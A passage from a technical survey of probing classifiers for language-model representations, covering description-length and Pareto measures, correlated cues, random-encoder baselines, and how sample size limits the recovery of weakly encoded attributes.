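- A: 100 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.1 = 220 bits
- B: 100 + 100 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.1 = 350 bits

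The final probes are equally good, so an ordinary test would show a tie. Encoding B takes 130 more bits because its probe needs more examples to perform as well. Researchers often report compression, which *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) defines as the length without any prediction divided by the actual length. Compression is 800/220 = 3.6 for A and 2.3 for B, and it would be 1 for a probe that learned nothing.

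Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo vectors | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

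The two contextual layers have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, and with another random seed the second layer is more accurate. Their code lengths differ by 20%, and the first layer has the shorter code with all five seeds. Accuracy and code length disagree more on the static vectors. The probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, since a static vector can't show whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, while a word's random tag is the same in every sentence. Yet the random tags take far more bits to send. With static vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random task in eight of ten probe settings, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

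Selectivity and code length rank the two contextual layers differently. In the table, selectivity is 5.6 points for the first layer and 7.9 for the second, but the first layer has the shorter code. A layer's selectivity is lower if words are easy to recognise from it. Code length measures only how easily the probe gets the tags right, so it doesn't show whether the probe did so by recognising words.

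Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that take more bits than they save. On the first contextual layer, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing amounts of data, and it suits sentence encodings because it doesn't need inputs to repeat. Comparisons need the same number of examples, since the early blocks, which take more bits per example, make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

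### Pareto curves and Bayesian evidence

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues object to any probing method based only on accuracy or only on simplicity. The most accurate probe is just the best system for the task, and we learn little about the vector from it. If simplicity is all that matters, the best vector is a one-hot encoding, which has one dimension for each word in the vocabulary and contains no grammar. When they measured complexity by the size of a linear probe's weights, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity.

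They therefore train many probes on each encoding and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a curve. The area under this curve gives the encoding a single score. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1. Encoding A reaches 90% accuracy at complexity 0.1 and 92% at 0.5, so its area is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.82. Encoding B reaches 60% and 95% at the same points, for an area of 0.72. A scores higher, even though the most accurate probe uses B, because a much simpler probe can recover the attribute from A.

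On parts of speech, simple probes did about as well as complex ones, so the curves were nearly flat and not very informative. Full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on, separated the encodings better. When complexity was measured by how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels, the area under the curve for English was 0.57 with BERT vectors and 0.40 with fastText vectors. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

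In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) derive a penalty for complexity from probability theory. They start with a prior over the functions that a type of probe might learn, and compute the average probability of the observed labels under that prior. This average is the Bayesian evidence for the combination of encoding and probe.

For example, suppose an encoding gives each of ten sentences a single number. A probe that uses a threshold to separate past tense from present can produce only 20 labellings of these sentences. If the prior treats them as equally likely, each has a probability of 1/20. A very flexible probe can produce all 1,024 labellings, each with a probability of 1/1,024. When a threshold separates the tenses, both probes fit perfectly, but the evidence for the threshold probe is about 51 times higher. Evidence is another form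 of description length, since describing the correct labels takes 4.3 bits with the threshold probe and 10 with the flexible one. When no threshold separates the tenses, the evidence for the threshold probe is zero, so the flexible probe has the higher evidence.

Immer and colleagues compare encodings using the best probe for each, chosen from linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers. For attributes of words and word pairs, the evidence usually favoured a hidden layer, whereas selectivity had favoured linear probes. Linear probes could also overfit, as when weak regularisation opened a gap between training and test loss on German parts of speech.

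Immer and colleagues also tested sentence encodings made by averaging token vectors. In two of the four tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and judging whether one text follows from another, a linear probe had the highest evidence for every encoding. But that evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors, and they suspect that the probes made little use of the encoding and mostly predicted the most frequent class. So a result that favors a linear probe does not always mean that the attribute is linearly encoded.

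The penalty for a probe's complexity still depends on the researcher's choice of prior, even though Immer and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no separate complexity measure. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues had already warned that researchers can always "hack" a prior to favour one probe over another.

### How much capacity is right

Simple probes make sense if researchers want to measure how easily an attribute can be read from a vector. Encrypting the vector should then lower a probe's score, and it does lower a linear probe's score. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were also selective over a wide range of settings, while finding an MLP that was both accurate and selective took a search.

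On the other hand, a weak probe can produce false negatives because, as Pimentel and colleagues argued, it underestimates the information in a vector. Training doesn't require a network's middle layers to be linearly readable, so a linear probe may fail for reasons that don't affect how the network works. Hewitt and Liang's own results partly support this. For predicting which word another word depends on, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of vectors, reached 91.0% after tuning for selectivity, and an MLP reached 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to recover some syntactic information.

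Both positions fix the probe's capacity in advance. The data give no reason to prefer 10 hidden units to 50, and any fixed choice favours the encodings that happen to suit it, as the SOMO results showed. Complexity-penalised measures avoid this by showing how much extra capacity improves performance, or by using the data to set the capacity. However, they still require researchers to choose a penalty.

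### Which simple probes

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that some probe families are privileged after all. Suppose two language models produce identical output scores for every input, and each computes those scores from its final-layer vectors with a linear map plus a constant. The vectors themselves can still differ. For example, doubling every number in one model's vectors and halving the weights of its map leaves its scores unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove that, if the vectors and the maps use all the available dimensions, the two models' final-layer vectors can differ only by an invertible affine transformation, meaning an invertible linear map plus a fixed shift.

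A fair family of probes should then work equally well on the original and transformed vectors. If one of its probes reads tense from the original vectors, another must produce the same scores from the transformed ones. Linear probes pass this test because new weights can compensate for the transformation. Probes limited to a few individual neurons fail because a transformation can spread one neuron's content across all the neurons. In one experiment, Lee and Kondor transformed the vectors and adjusted a full quadratic probe to match, and its scores stayed the same. A probe restricted to 50 terms did far worse after the transformation than a constant prediction.

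Lee and Kondor add a second requirement to keep the probes simple. Any weighted sum of two probes in the family must also belong to it, and a fixed number of coefficients must be enough to describe every member. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to a given degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of dimensions, which covers the Gaussian probe.

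This justifies linear probes better than habit does, because they are the smallest family that can use the vector at all. It is a weaker argument against MLP probes. MLPs pass the symmetry test because their first layer can absorb any affine transformation. They fail the second requirement because the sum of two MLPs with 50 hidden units generally needs 100 hidden units, but someone who doesn't accept that definition of simplicity has no reason to reject them. The symmetry also holds only for the final layer. It extends to sentence encodings that average final-layer vectors, because averaging and transforming can happen in either order, but not to encodings that take the maximum in each dimension.

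The same test counts against the nuclear norm, one of the complexity measures in *Pareto Probing*, which adds up the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix. If every number in the encoding is doubled, the probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, so its nuclear norm halves even though the attribute is no easier to read. The rank of the matrix doesn't change under this rescaling.

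Lee and Kondor also tested whether a degree-2 probe helps in practice. They trained probes to predict whether a subject and verb agreed in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes on each word as input. On three Pythia models, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a quadratic probe with a single product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic probe fitted the training data almost perfectly but reached only 0.82 to 0.87 on new pairs, so the additional capacity hurt generalization.

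The subject and the verb in each pair came from different sentences. The network never processed the two words together, so its vectors could not record whether they agreed. The quadratic probe computed agreement itself from the grammatical number of each word.

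## When a correlated property supplies the answer

A probe that is too simple to memorise anything may still score well by detecting a property other than the one it is meant to test. This happens when the two properties usually occur together. For example, if most sentences with a past-tense main verb also have other past-tense verbs, a probe can do well on the Tense task by detecting the most common tense in the sentence. Selectivity doesn't reveal this problem because it measures memorisation.

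### The most common tense in the sentence

The most common tense in a sentence is a cue to the tense of its main verb. Conneau and colleagues found that the two match in 95.2% of their Tense test sentences. The equivalent figures are 75.9% for subject number and 78.7% for object number.

A probe can score well on Tense by relying mostly on the balance of tenses in a sentence. An MLP probe scored 89.1% with averaged static word vectors, which reflect this balance because static vectors reflect the tense of individual verb forms. The averages contain no word order, and so very little that could identify the main verb.

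Conneau and colleagues also trained a simpler baseline without sentence vectors, a naive Bayes classifier on weighted word counts, which scored 77.7% on Tense. Because no main-verb form appears in both the training and test sets, the classifier had to rely on other verbs. The best signs of the past tense included "sensed", "lied" and "announced", and the best signs of the present included "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns".

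| | Tense | SubjNum | ObjNum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the most common value is the right answer | 95.2% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Word counts, naive Bayes | 77.7% | 68.9% | 64.0% |
| Averaged static vectors, MLP | 89.1% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| BiLSTM with random weights, MLP | 89.2% | 85.8% | 81.9% |
| BiLSTM trained on translation into French, MLP | 89.5% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

On Tense, the trained encoder beats the averaged static vectors by 0.4 points, which is within sampling error. The best Tense score in the benchmark is 91.5%, below the 95.2% that a perfect detector of the most common tense would reach. These scores therefore give no evidence that any of the encodings identifies the main verb, though they don't rule it out.

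The scores for subject number are better evidence. To reach 90.3%, the probe on the trained encoder must correctly classify at least 60% of the sentences in which the most common number is not the answer, even if it classifies all the others correctly. For object number, the minimum is 49%. The averaged static vectors also score higher on subject number than the cue alone allows, with a minimum of 26%, so they must contain other hints, perhaps from verb forms such as "was" and "were".

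Averaged vectors also did surprisingly well on TopConst, the task about a sentence's largest phrases, scoring 68.1% against 41.9% for word counts. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vectors reflect parts of speech, which provide clues to the sentence's structure. For example, a question such as "How long before you leave us again?" must contain a question word and will often contain an auxiliary verb.

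Baselines can also reveal flaws in the data. On SOMO, the task of detecting whether a word has been replaced, the word-count classifier scored 38.0%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing all its answers would give 62%, so word counts do carry a signal, although Conneau and colleagues concluded that superficial cues don't reveal the replacement. The likely cause is that the researchers divided the data so that no word serves as a replacement in more than one set. A word that marks altered sentences in training can therefore appear in the test set only as an ordinary word.

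### A cue that is right nine times in ten

Suppose a test set has 1,000 sentences, half with a past-tense main verb and half with a present-tense one. In 900 of them, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The table shows three probes that all score 90% on this set. The last column gives their accuracy on a balanced test set, where the main verb's tense matches the most common tense in half of the sentences.

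| What the probe detects | 900 matching sentences | 100 conflicting sentences | All 1,000 | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most common tense | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Some of each | 95% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| The main verb's tense, with 10% random errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The conflicting sentences completely separate these probes, which the ordinary test can't distinguish. Researchers don't need new data for this comparison if the original test set is large enough. In the Tense data, 4.8% of the 10,000 test sentences are conflicting, and those 480 sentences are enough to measure accuracy to within a few points.

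Balancing only the test set shows what the probe relies on, but not whether the vector encodes the main verb's tense. If the cue matches the label in 90% of the training sentences and is easier to decode than the tense, training will give the cue most of the weight. The probe will then fail on sentences where the cue and the tense conflict, even if a different weighted sum would have recovered the tense. To find out whether such a sum exists, researchers have to balance the training set too, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

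Balancing works only for cues that someone has thought of. Testing on a kind of sentence not used in training offers some protection against other cues, because a cue that works in one kind of sentence often doesn't work in another.

### Encoders with random weights

If a probe does as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its success can't be due to what the network learned. In the 2018 benchmark, probes on a BiLSTM with random weights do nearly as well on several tasks as probes on the trained version, and there are competing explanations for this.

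The name "untrained" is misleading, because all the encoders Conneau and colleagues tested receive pretrained fastText word vectors as input, and random weights only mix them. This is enough to explain the untrained encoder's Tense score, which is only 0.1 points above that of a plain average of the same vectors.

Random weights can also preserve word order. A recurrent network multiplies its state by the same matrix at every step, so a word's effect on the final encoding depends on its position, even if the matrix is random. This fits the results on BShift, where the probe must detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The random BiLSTM scored 70.6%, while the averaged word vectors, which ignore order, scored 50.8%.

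Neither explanation works for SOMO. The random BiLSTM did far better than the averaged vectors, and knowing a word's position shouldn't help because the replaced word can be anywhere. Conneau and colleagues attributed the BiLSTM's result to its architecture. They also compared the probe with human judges. People tended to accept sentences, including altered ones that happen to make sense, such as "I didn't come here to reunite you" (originally "undermine"). The probe labelled 83% of the sentences as altered, and the researchers could see no clear reason for its mistakes.

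The benchmark's other scores suggest that pooling affects SOMO results. When the same random BiLSTM represents the sentence by its last state instead of the maximum in each dimension, its score drops from 73.3% to 51.1%. Across all training objectives, scores range from 61.4% to 73.6% for encoders that take the maximum and from 49.6% to 55.6% for those that use the last state. Perhaps the replacement words tend to have unusual vectors, and taking the maximum preserves their extreme values. If so, the probe may be detecting unusual vectors instead of words that don't fit the sentence.

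A probe may also score well because the test items are too easy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of them. They counted the test items that had also appeared in training with only one label, which a probe could answer from memory. These made up 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset and 87% in a dataset of names, but only 3% in a dataset of relations between nouns.

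They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies that had random weights. On the part-of-speech dataset, an MLP probe's accuracy fell from about 97% to 83% with BERT, and from about 80% to 28% with the random copy. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lost more accuracy than the trained models.

This explains why random encoders can score well. It explains less about trained encoders, because the filter removes exactly the items that a memorising probe gets right, and a probe on BERT could still be using some other cue. Filtering also does not always separate trained encoders from random ones. On one filtered dataset, a linear probe predicting whether two words are directly linked in the parse tree scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random copy.

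Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether researchers need description length for large datasets. They argue that, for a simple probe, the complexity penalty depends only on the number of weights and examples, so it is the same for trained and random encoders. But the total code length also depends on how well the probe predicts the labels, which varies with the encoder.

### Information about neighbouring words

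Comparing against a random encoder is not a complete safeguard either, because a trained network may preserve the words of the sentence better than a random one. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tested how well the words around a given word can be predicted from its vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units on 43,124 examples to predict a nearby word from a vocabulary of 8,282.

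The probes predicted the next word from BERT's vectors with 62.3% accuracy and the previous word with 51.2%, using the best layer for each. Accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. In the input layer, where the vectors contain no context, accuracy was at most about 12%. With ELMo's best layer, accuracy reached about 44% for the immediate neighbours.

Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that researchers should have to reject what they call the context-only hypothesis before claiming that vectors encode linguistic structure. According to this hypothesis, a probe uses only the identity of neighbouring words. For example, a word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective, so a probe that can detect "the" needs no representation of parts of speech.

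They argue that none of the usual baselines can rule out the hypothesis. Random word vectors and random labels test only memorisation, and static vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. A network with random weights does mix in information about the neighbours, but a trained network may preserve that information more clearly or preserve it for more useful neighbours.

Restricting the probe didn't help in Kunz and Kuhlmann's experiments. With up to 1,024 training examples, probes for the type of relation between two words did better on BERT's input layer. If the middle layers encoded grammatical relations directly, their advantage over the input layer should have grown as the training data shrank. Vector length also affected the results. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of ELMo's static vectors to a copy of itself, which adds no information, probes learned faster from the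 doubled vectors and outperformed probes on ELMo's first contextual layer for much of the training.

These experiments show only that probes could use neighbouring words. It would be hard for a probe with 64 hidden units to work out a distant grammatical relation from imprecise information about a few neighbours. Still, the hypothesis that probes rely on neighbouring words is difficult to reject in principle, because a sentence's words and their order determine everything a parser can label. It is most plausible for local attributes such as part of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that it could also explain why probes find parts of speech in early layers and more global syntax in the middle ones, since information about immediate neighbours peaks in earlier layers than information about more distant words.

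### Separating grammaticality from probability and plausibility

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable and more plausible than ungrammatical ones, and language models learn to predict probable text. A probe for grammaticality could therefore be detecting probability. Two studies from 2026 tried to rule this out.

Li and Kim used mass-mean probes, which classify a sentence by the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. They first fitted probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested them on 67 datasets from BLiMP, a benchmark in which each dataset covers one type of error. The probes' success rate ranged from 13.4% of datasets for the smallest of the 25 models to 94.0% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

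Next, they fitted each probe to a single BLiMP dataset and tested it on 40. A probe fitted to subject–verb agreement, for instance, had to classify sentences with other kinds of errors. On average, the probes succeeded on 55.9% of these pairs of datasets. Excluding pairs in which both datasets covered the same phenomenon lowered the rate by only 2.2 points, so cues specific to one phenomenon can't explain most of the successes. As a check, they probed the token just before the error, where the two versions of a sentence are equally grammatical, and found no signal.

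They then tested 26 datasets on properties that often accompany grammaticality, such as plausibility, truth and emotional arousal. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on these properties in 11.2% of cases, and probes for these properties succeeded on grammaticality in 11.5%. The low rates suggest that the properties are mostly separate from grammaticality, although a property that the vectors barely encode would also produce a low rate.

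To test whether probes relied on probability, Li and Kim fitted them to grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth, reversing the usual relation between probability and grammaticality. A probe that relied on probability would then misclassify new sentences, but no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. Similarly, probes fitted to plausible sentences lost an average of 1.1 points on nonsensical ones.

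Finally, they removed the direction of the correlated properties, φ, from the direction of grammaticality, θ:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

If θ is (3, 4) and φ is (1, 0), for example, subtracting the part of θ that lies along φ leaves θ′ = (0, 4), which is perpendicular to φ. The probes worked about as well with θ′ as with θ. When φ was instead the average direction of other grammaticality probes, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the subtraction can remove a shared signal. But it removes only one direction at a time, so a correlated property that affects several directions could still contribute.

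The threshold for success, a five-point margin over shuffled labels, is also lenient. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English. The vectors seem to contain a general signal of grammaticality, but the probes recover it only roughly.

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies in which they had inserted, deleted or shuffled up to five words. These changes also make a sentence less probable, so probability is a confound in the training data. The test sentences came from BLiMP and other benchmarks, where the errors are subtler.

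On BLiMP, the probes' AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for the length-adjusted probability each model assigned to the sentence. Probability did better than the probes on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that merely reproduced the sentence's probability would have scored the same as probability on both tests.

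Adding the probability to the probe's input brought no consistent improvement, but the probe may still use it. Wang and colleagues could predict the probability fairly well from the last token's vector alone, so the probe already had access to most of that information. The probes' performance varied widely by type of error. With Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC was 0.97 for agreement between determiners and nouns ("these dogs") but 0.63 for quantifiers. The probe may therefore detect some types of error, or cues that accompany them, more than grammaticality in general.

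### Static vectors as a baseline for places and dates

Researchers have also used probes to argue that language models represent the world beyond language. One study showed that linear probes can predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's internal states. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, using the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people.

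He measured success by R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts. Averaging the static vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 and 0.78. Part of the gap exists because word vectors can't distinguish people or places with the same name. Static vectors trained for individual Wikipedia articles avoid this problem. On the items they cover, they scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for the year of death, compared with about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama-2.

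Here the correlated property is the country or the century. Places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so similar words occur near their names. Guessing that each place lies at the average location of the places in its country would give an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was just 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static methods. When Barenholtz trained the probes without one continent and tested them on it, every type of vector did worse than always predicting the average.

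He then removed from Llama-2's vectors everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained new probes on the remainder. The new probes' overall R² was close to zero, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude. The vectors therefore contain more detailed geography than the ordinary probe used. Similarly, a probe that relies on the most common tense can miss the main verb's tense.

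Barenholtz found similar overlaps for inner states. Averaged static vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. The static vectors also identified, 41% to 51% of the time, which of 12 emotions a story described, although the writing instructions had banned the emotion's name and its synonyms.

The comparison shows how much of a score word associations can explain, so evidence for anything beyond those associations has to come from the rest of the score. These results do not show that language models lack a representation of these properties. Static vectors are also learned from large amounts of text, and the article vectors had an advantage because each was already matched to the specific person or place that the name referred to.

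### Predicting the vector from several attributes

All the methods so far predict an attribute from a vector. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the vector from several sets of attributes at once. The probe's error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the attributes fail to predict. The researchers then remove one set of attributes, refit the regression and measure how much the error grows.

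Suppose that word identity and syntax together leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and that this rises to 43% without syntax, 60% without word identity, and 75% without either. The unique contribution of syntax is then 3 points, and that of word identity is 20. Together they contribute 35 points, so the other 12 come from information they share. An ordinary probe for part of speech could succeed using only this shared information.

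Conditional probing also controls for a correlated property, but the encoding probe can compare several properties on one scale. In wav2vec2, a network that processes speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures aren't comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty, but the encoding probe showed that speech sounds accounted for more of the variation in the vectors than speaker identity did.

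To study syntax, Shen and colleagues used about 180,000 token vectors from BERT and about 230,000 vectors from wav2vec2. They represented words with static fastText vectors and syntax with a second set of attributes. Removing the word information increased the error more than removing syntax did, but removing syntax also increased it in every model tested. They conclude that word identity alone doesn't explain why probes can decode syntax.

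That conclusion depends on what each set contains. The syntactic set includes word position and sentence length as well as part of speech, grammatical relation and tree depth. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from position alone. Neither set includes the neighbouring words that Kunz and Kuhlmann recovered from BERT, which correlate with part of speech. A regression can separate only the properties that researchers include. Shen and colleagues note that a set's measured contribution also depends on its number of dimensions and how much detail it records.

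## Why weakly encoded attributes are hard to recover

An attribute can be easy to decode even if it explains only a small share of the variation that an encoding probe measures. An ordinary probe is limited by how far apart the classes are relative to other variation along the same directions. When that separation is small, the probe needs many training examples, and with too few it scores near chance even though the attribute is in the vector.

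### A small share of the variance or a small separation

Suppose an encoding consists of two numbers. The first averages 0.1 for past-tense sentences and −0.1 for present-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each tense. The second depends only on topic and has a standard deviation of 10. Tense explains about 0.01% of the total variance, yet a threshold at zero on the first number classifies practically every sentence correctly.

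Now suppose a second encoding is a single number that averages 0.5 for past-tense sentences and −0.5 for present-tense ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each tense. Tense explains 20% of the variance, but the two bell curves overlap so much that no probe can be right more than 69% of the time, which makes this encoding, unlike the first, weak for decoding.

The difference lies in the separation s, the distance between the class means in units of the standard deviation within a class. It is 20 in the first example and 1 in the second. With several dimensions, it comes from the same squared distance that a Gaussian probe uses:

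s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

If both classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, the best possible accuracy is Φ(s/2), where s is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Hai and Li (2026) prove in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that, under these assumptions, the best possible AUROC is Φ(s/√2), even for nonlinear probes.

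Dividing the first number in the first example by 10 leaves s unchanged, because the noise shrinks by the same factor as the distance between the means. An unregularised logistic regression learns a weight ten times as large and gives the same probabilities. A Gaussian probe also gives the same answers, because Σ⁻¹ cancels the change.

Other probes are sensitive to scale. Regularised linear probes are usually trained with a penalty on their squared weights. If a dimension shrinks by a factor of 10, its weight must be ten times as large to have the same effect, which makes the penalty on that weight a hundred times as large, so training may produce a smaller weight instead. Even without a penalty, many different sets of weights can fit a small training set perfectly, and scale can affect which of them training finds. In a difference-in-means probe, shrinking a dimension by a factor of 10 shrinks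 its weight by the same factor, so its contribution to the score shrinks by a factor of 100.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few to simplify the data. This can remove a small-scale attribute completely. In the first example, the first component is almost exactly the topic number, so a probe trained on that component alone can't detect tense, no matter how much training data it has.

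### A network that uses a low-variance feature

This also happens in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature is the value of one bit, and the hard one is whether the sum of four other bits is odd. The networks learned to compute both features perfectly on new inputs, and each feature determines exactly one output.

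The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the experiment, the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which required at least four components.

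The hard feature accounts for little of the layer's variance, but it isn't weakly encoded. The network's output is a weighted sum of this layer and is always correct, so a linear probe with enough data could be correct too. Someone who looked only at the components that explain the most variance would miss a feature that the network depends on as much as the easy one.

The gap arises mainly because the network learns the easy feature first and because the hard feature can take several forms that are not linear transformations of one another. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. With a moderate amount of dropout, however, some training methods eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

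These inputs are strings of bits, but Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences generated from a grammar. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural, and the sentence's emotional tone (positive, neutral or negative) explained more than its tense. The researchers suggest that features with more possible values take up more of the variance. Tense and number have only two values each, so a method that favours high-variance directions may well neglect them.

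### How accuracy depends on the number of examples

In a simple case, we can calculate how much harder a small separation makes an attribute to recover. Suppose encodings have 768 dimensions, which vary independently with variance 1 within each tense. The two class means are a distance s apart. A researcher trains a difference-in-means probe on n sentences, half in each tense.

Each class average comes from n/2 sentences, so its error has a variance of 2/n in every dimension, and the error in the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n. The probe's weights are therefore the true difference, which has length s, plus a random error vector with a squared length of about 4·768/n. In so many dimensions, the error is almost perpendicular to the true difference, so the squared length of the weights is about s² + 4·768/n.

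Only the part of the weights along the true difference separates the classes. On average, it puts the score of a past-tense sentence s²/2 above the threshold and that of a present-tense sentence s²/2 below it. The error vector adds noise, because it gives weight to variation that has nothing to do with tense. Since every dimension has a variance of 1, the standard deviation of the score within a class equals the length of the weights. Dividing the distance from the threshold by this standard deviation gives the accuracy:

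accuracy ≈ Φ(s² / (2√(s² + 4·768/n)))

With unlimited data, the second term under the root disappears and the accuracy reaches its ceiling, Φ(s/2).

| Separation | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences | 10,000 sentences | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 51% | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| s = 1 | 54% | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| s = 2 | 63% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| s = 4 | 88% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Probes can reach only limited accuracy on a weakly encoded attribute, and they also need more data to approach that limit. The error in a probe's weights equals the true difference in length when the number of training sentences is n = 4·768/s², where s is the separation. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data needed, so n is 192 for s = 4 but 3,072 for s = 1.

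Rescaling can greatly reduce this probe's accuracy. Suppose that, in the case with s = 4 and 1,000 sentences, the one direction that carries tense is shrunk by a factor of 10. The separation is still 4, and an ideal probe would still be right 98% of the time. But the accuracy of the difference-in-means probe drops from 97% to 52%, because the errors in the other 767 directions now outweigh the signal.

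The finite test set adds a second source of error. With m test sentences and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). When p is near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 test sentences, 1.6 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. For s = 1, a probe trained on 100 sentences has a true accuracy of 54%. That is less than one standard error above chance with 100 test sentences and about seven with 10,000.

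### Why a Gaussian probe can need more data

A Gaussian probe also has to estimate how the dimensions vary together. Estimating this doesn't help in this example because the dimensions are independent, but researchers rarely know that in advance.

If the probe fits one covariance matrix for both classes, a standard approximation for its accuracy is to multiply the number inside Φ by √(1 − 768/n). With n = 1,000 sentences, accuracy falls from 60% to 55% for s = 1 and from 97% to 81% for s = 4.

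A Gaussian probe that fits a separate covariance matrix for each class needs far more sentences than the difference in means. With 1,000 sentences, each class has only 500, too few for its matrix to have an inverse without a prior. When n is much larger than 768, the estimation errors add roughly 2·768²/n under the square root in the accuracy formula. With 10,000 sentences and s = 1, this term is about 118, and the other two total 1.3. Accuracy is then about 52%, compared with 67% for the difference in means. To reach 60%, the Gaussian probe would need around 400,000 sentences, compared with 1,000 for the difference in means. The error in each matrix entry is small, but every test score combines hundreds of thousands of these errors.

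A prior that pulls the two matrices towards a common one would reduce this loss. The extra parameters help more than they hurt if the classes differ in spread. But if the two classes have the same shape and are only slightly shifted from each other, the more flexible probe is much more likely to miss the attribute.

### Rare values, many classes and noisy labels

The calculation so far assumes two equally common classes. For classes of size n₁ and n₀, the error variance of the difference in means is 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ per dimension, so it depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. If only 50 of 1,000 training sentences have the rarer value, the weights are about as noisy as with 190 sentences split evenly between the classes. For s = 1, accuracy averaged over the two classes is then at most 55%, instead of 60%.

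More classes also leave fewer examples of each. With 1,000 sentences spread evenly over eight tree depths, any two depths together have only 250 sentences. For s = 1, a probe choosing between only those two depths would be right 55% of the time. The real task is harder because the probe must pick the correct depth from all eight.

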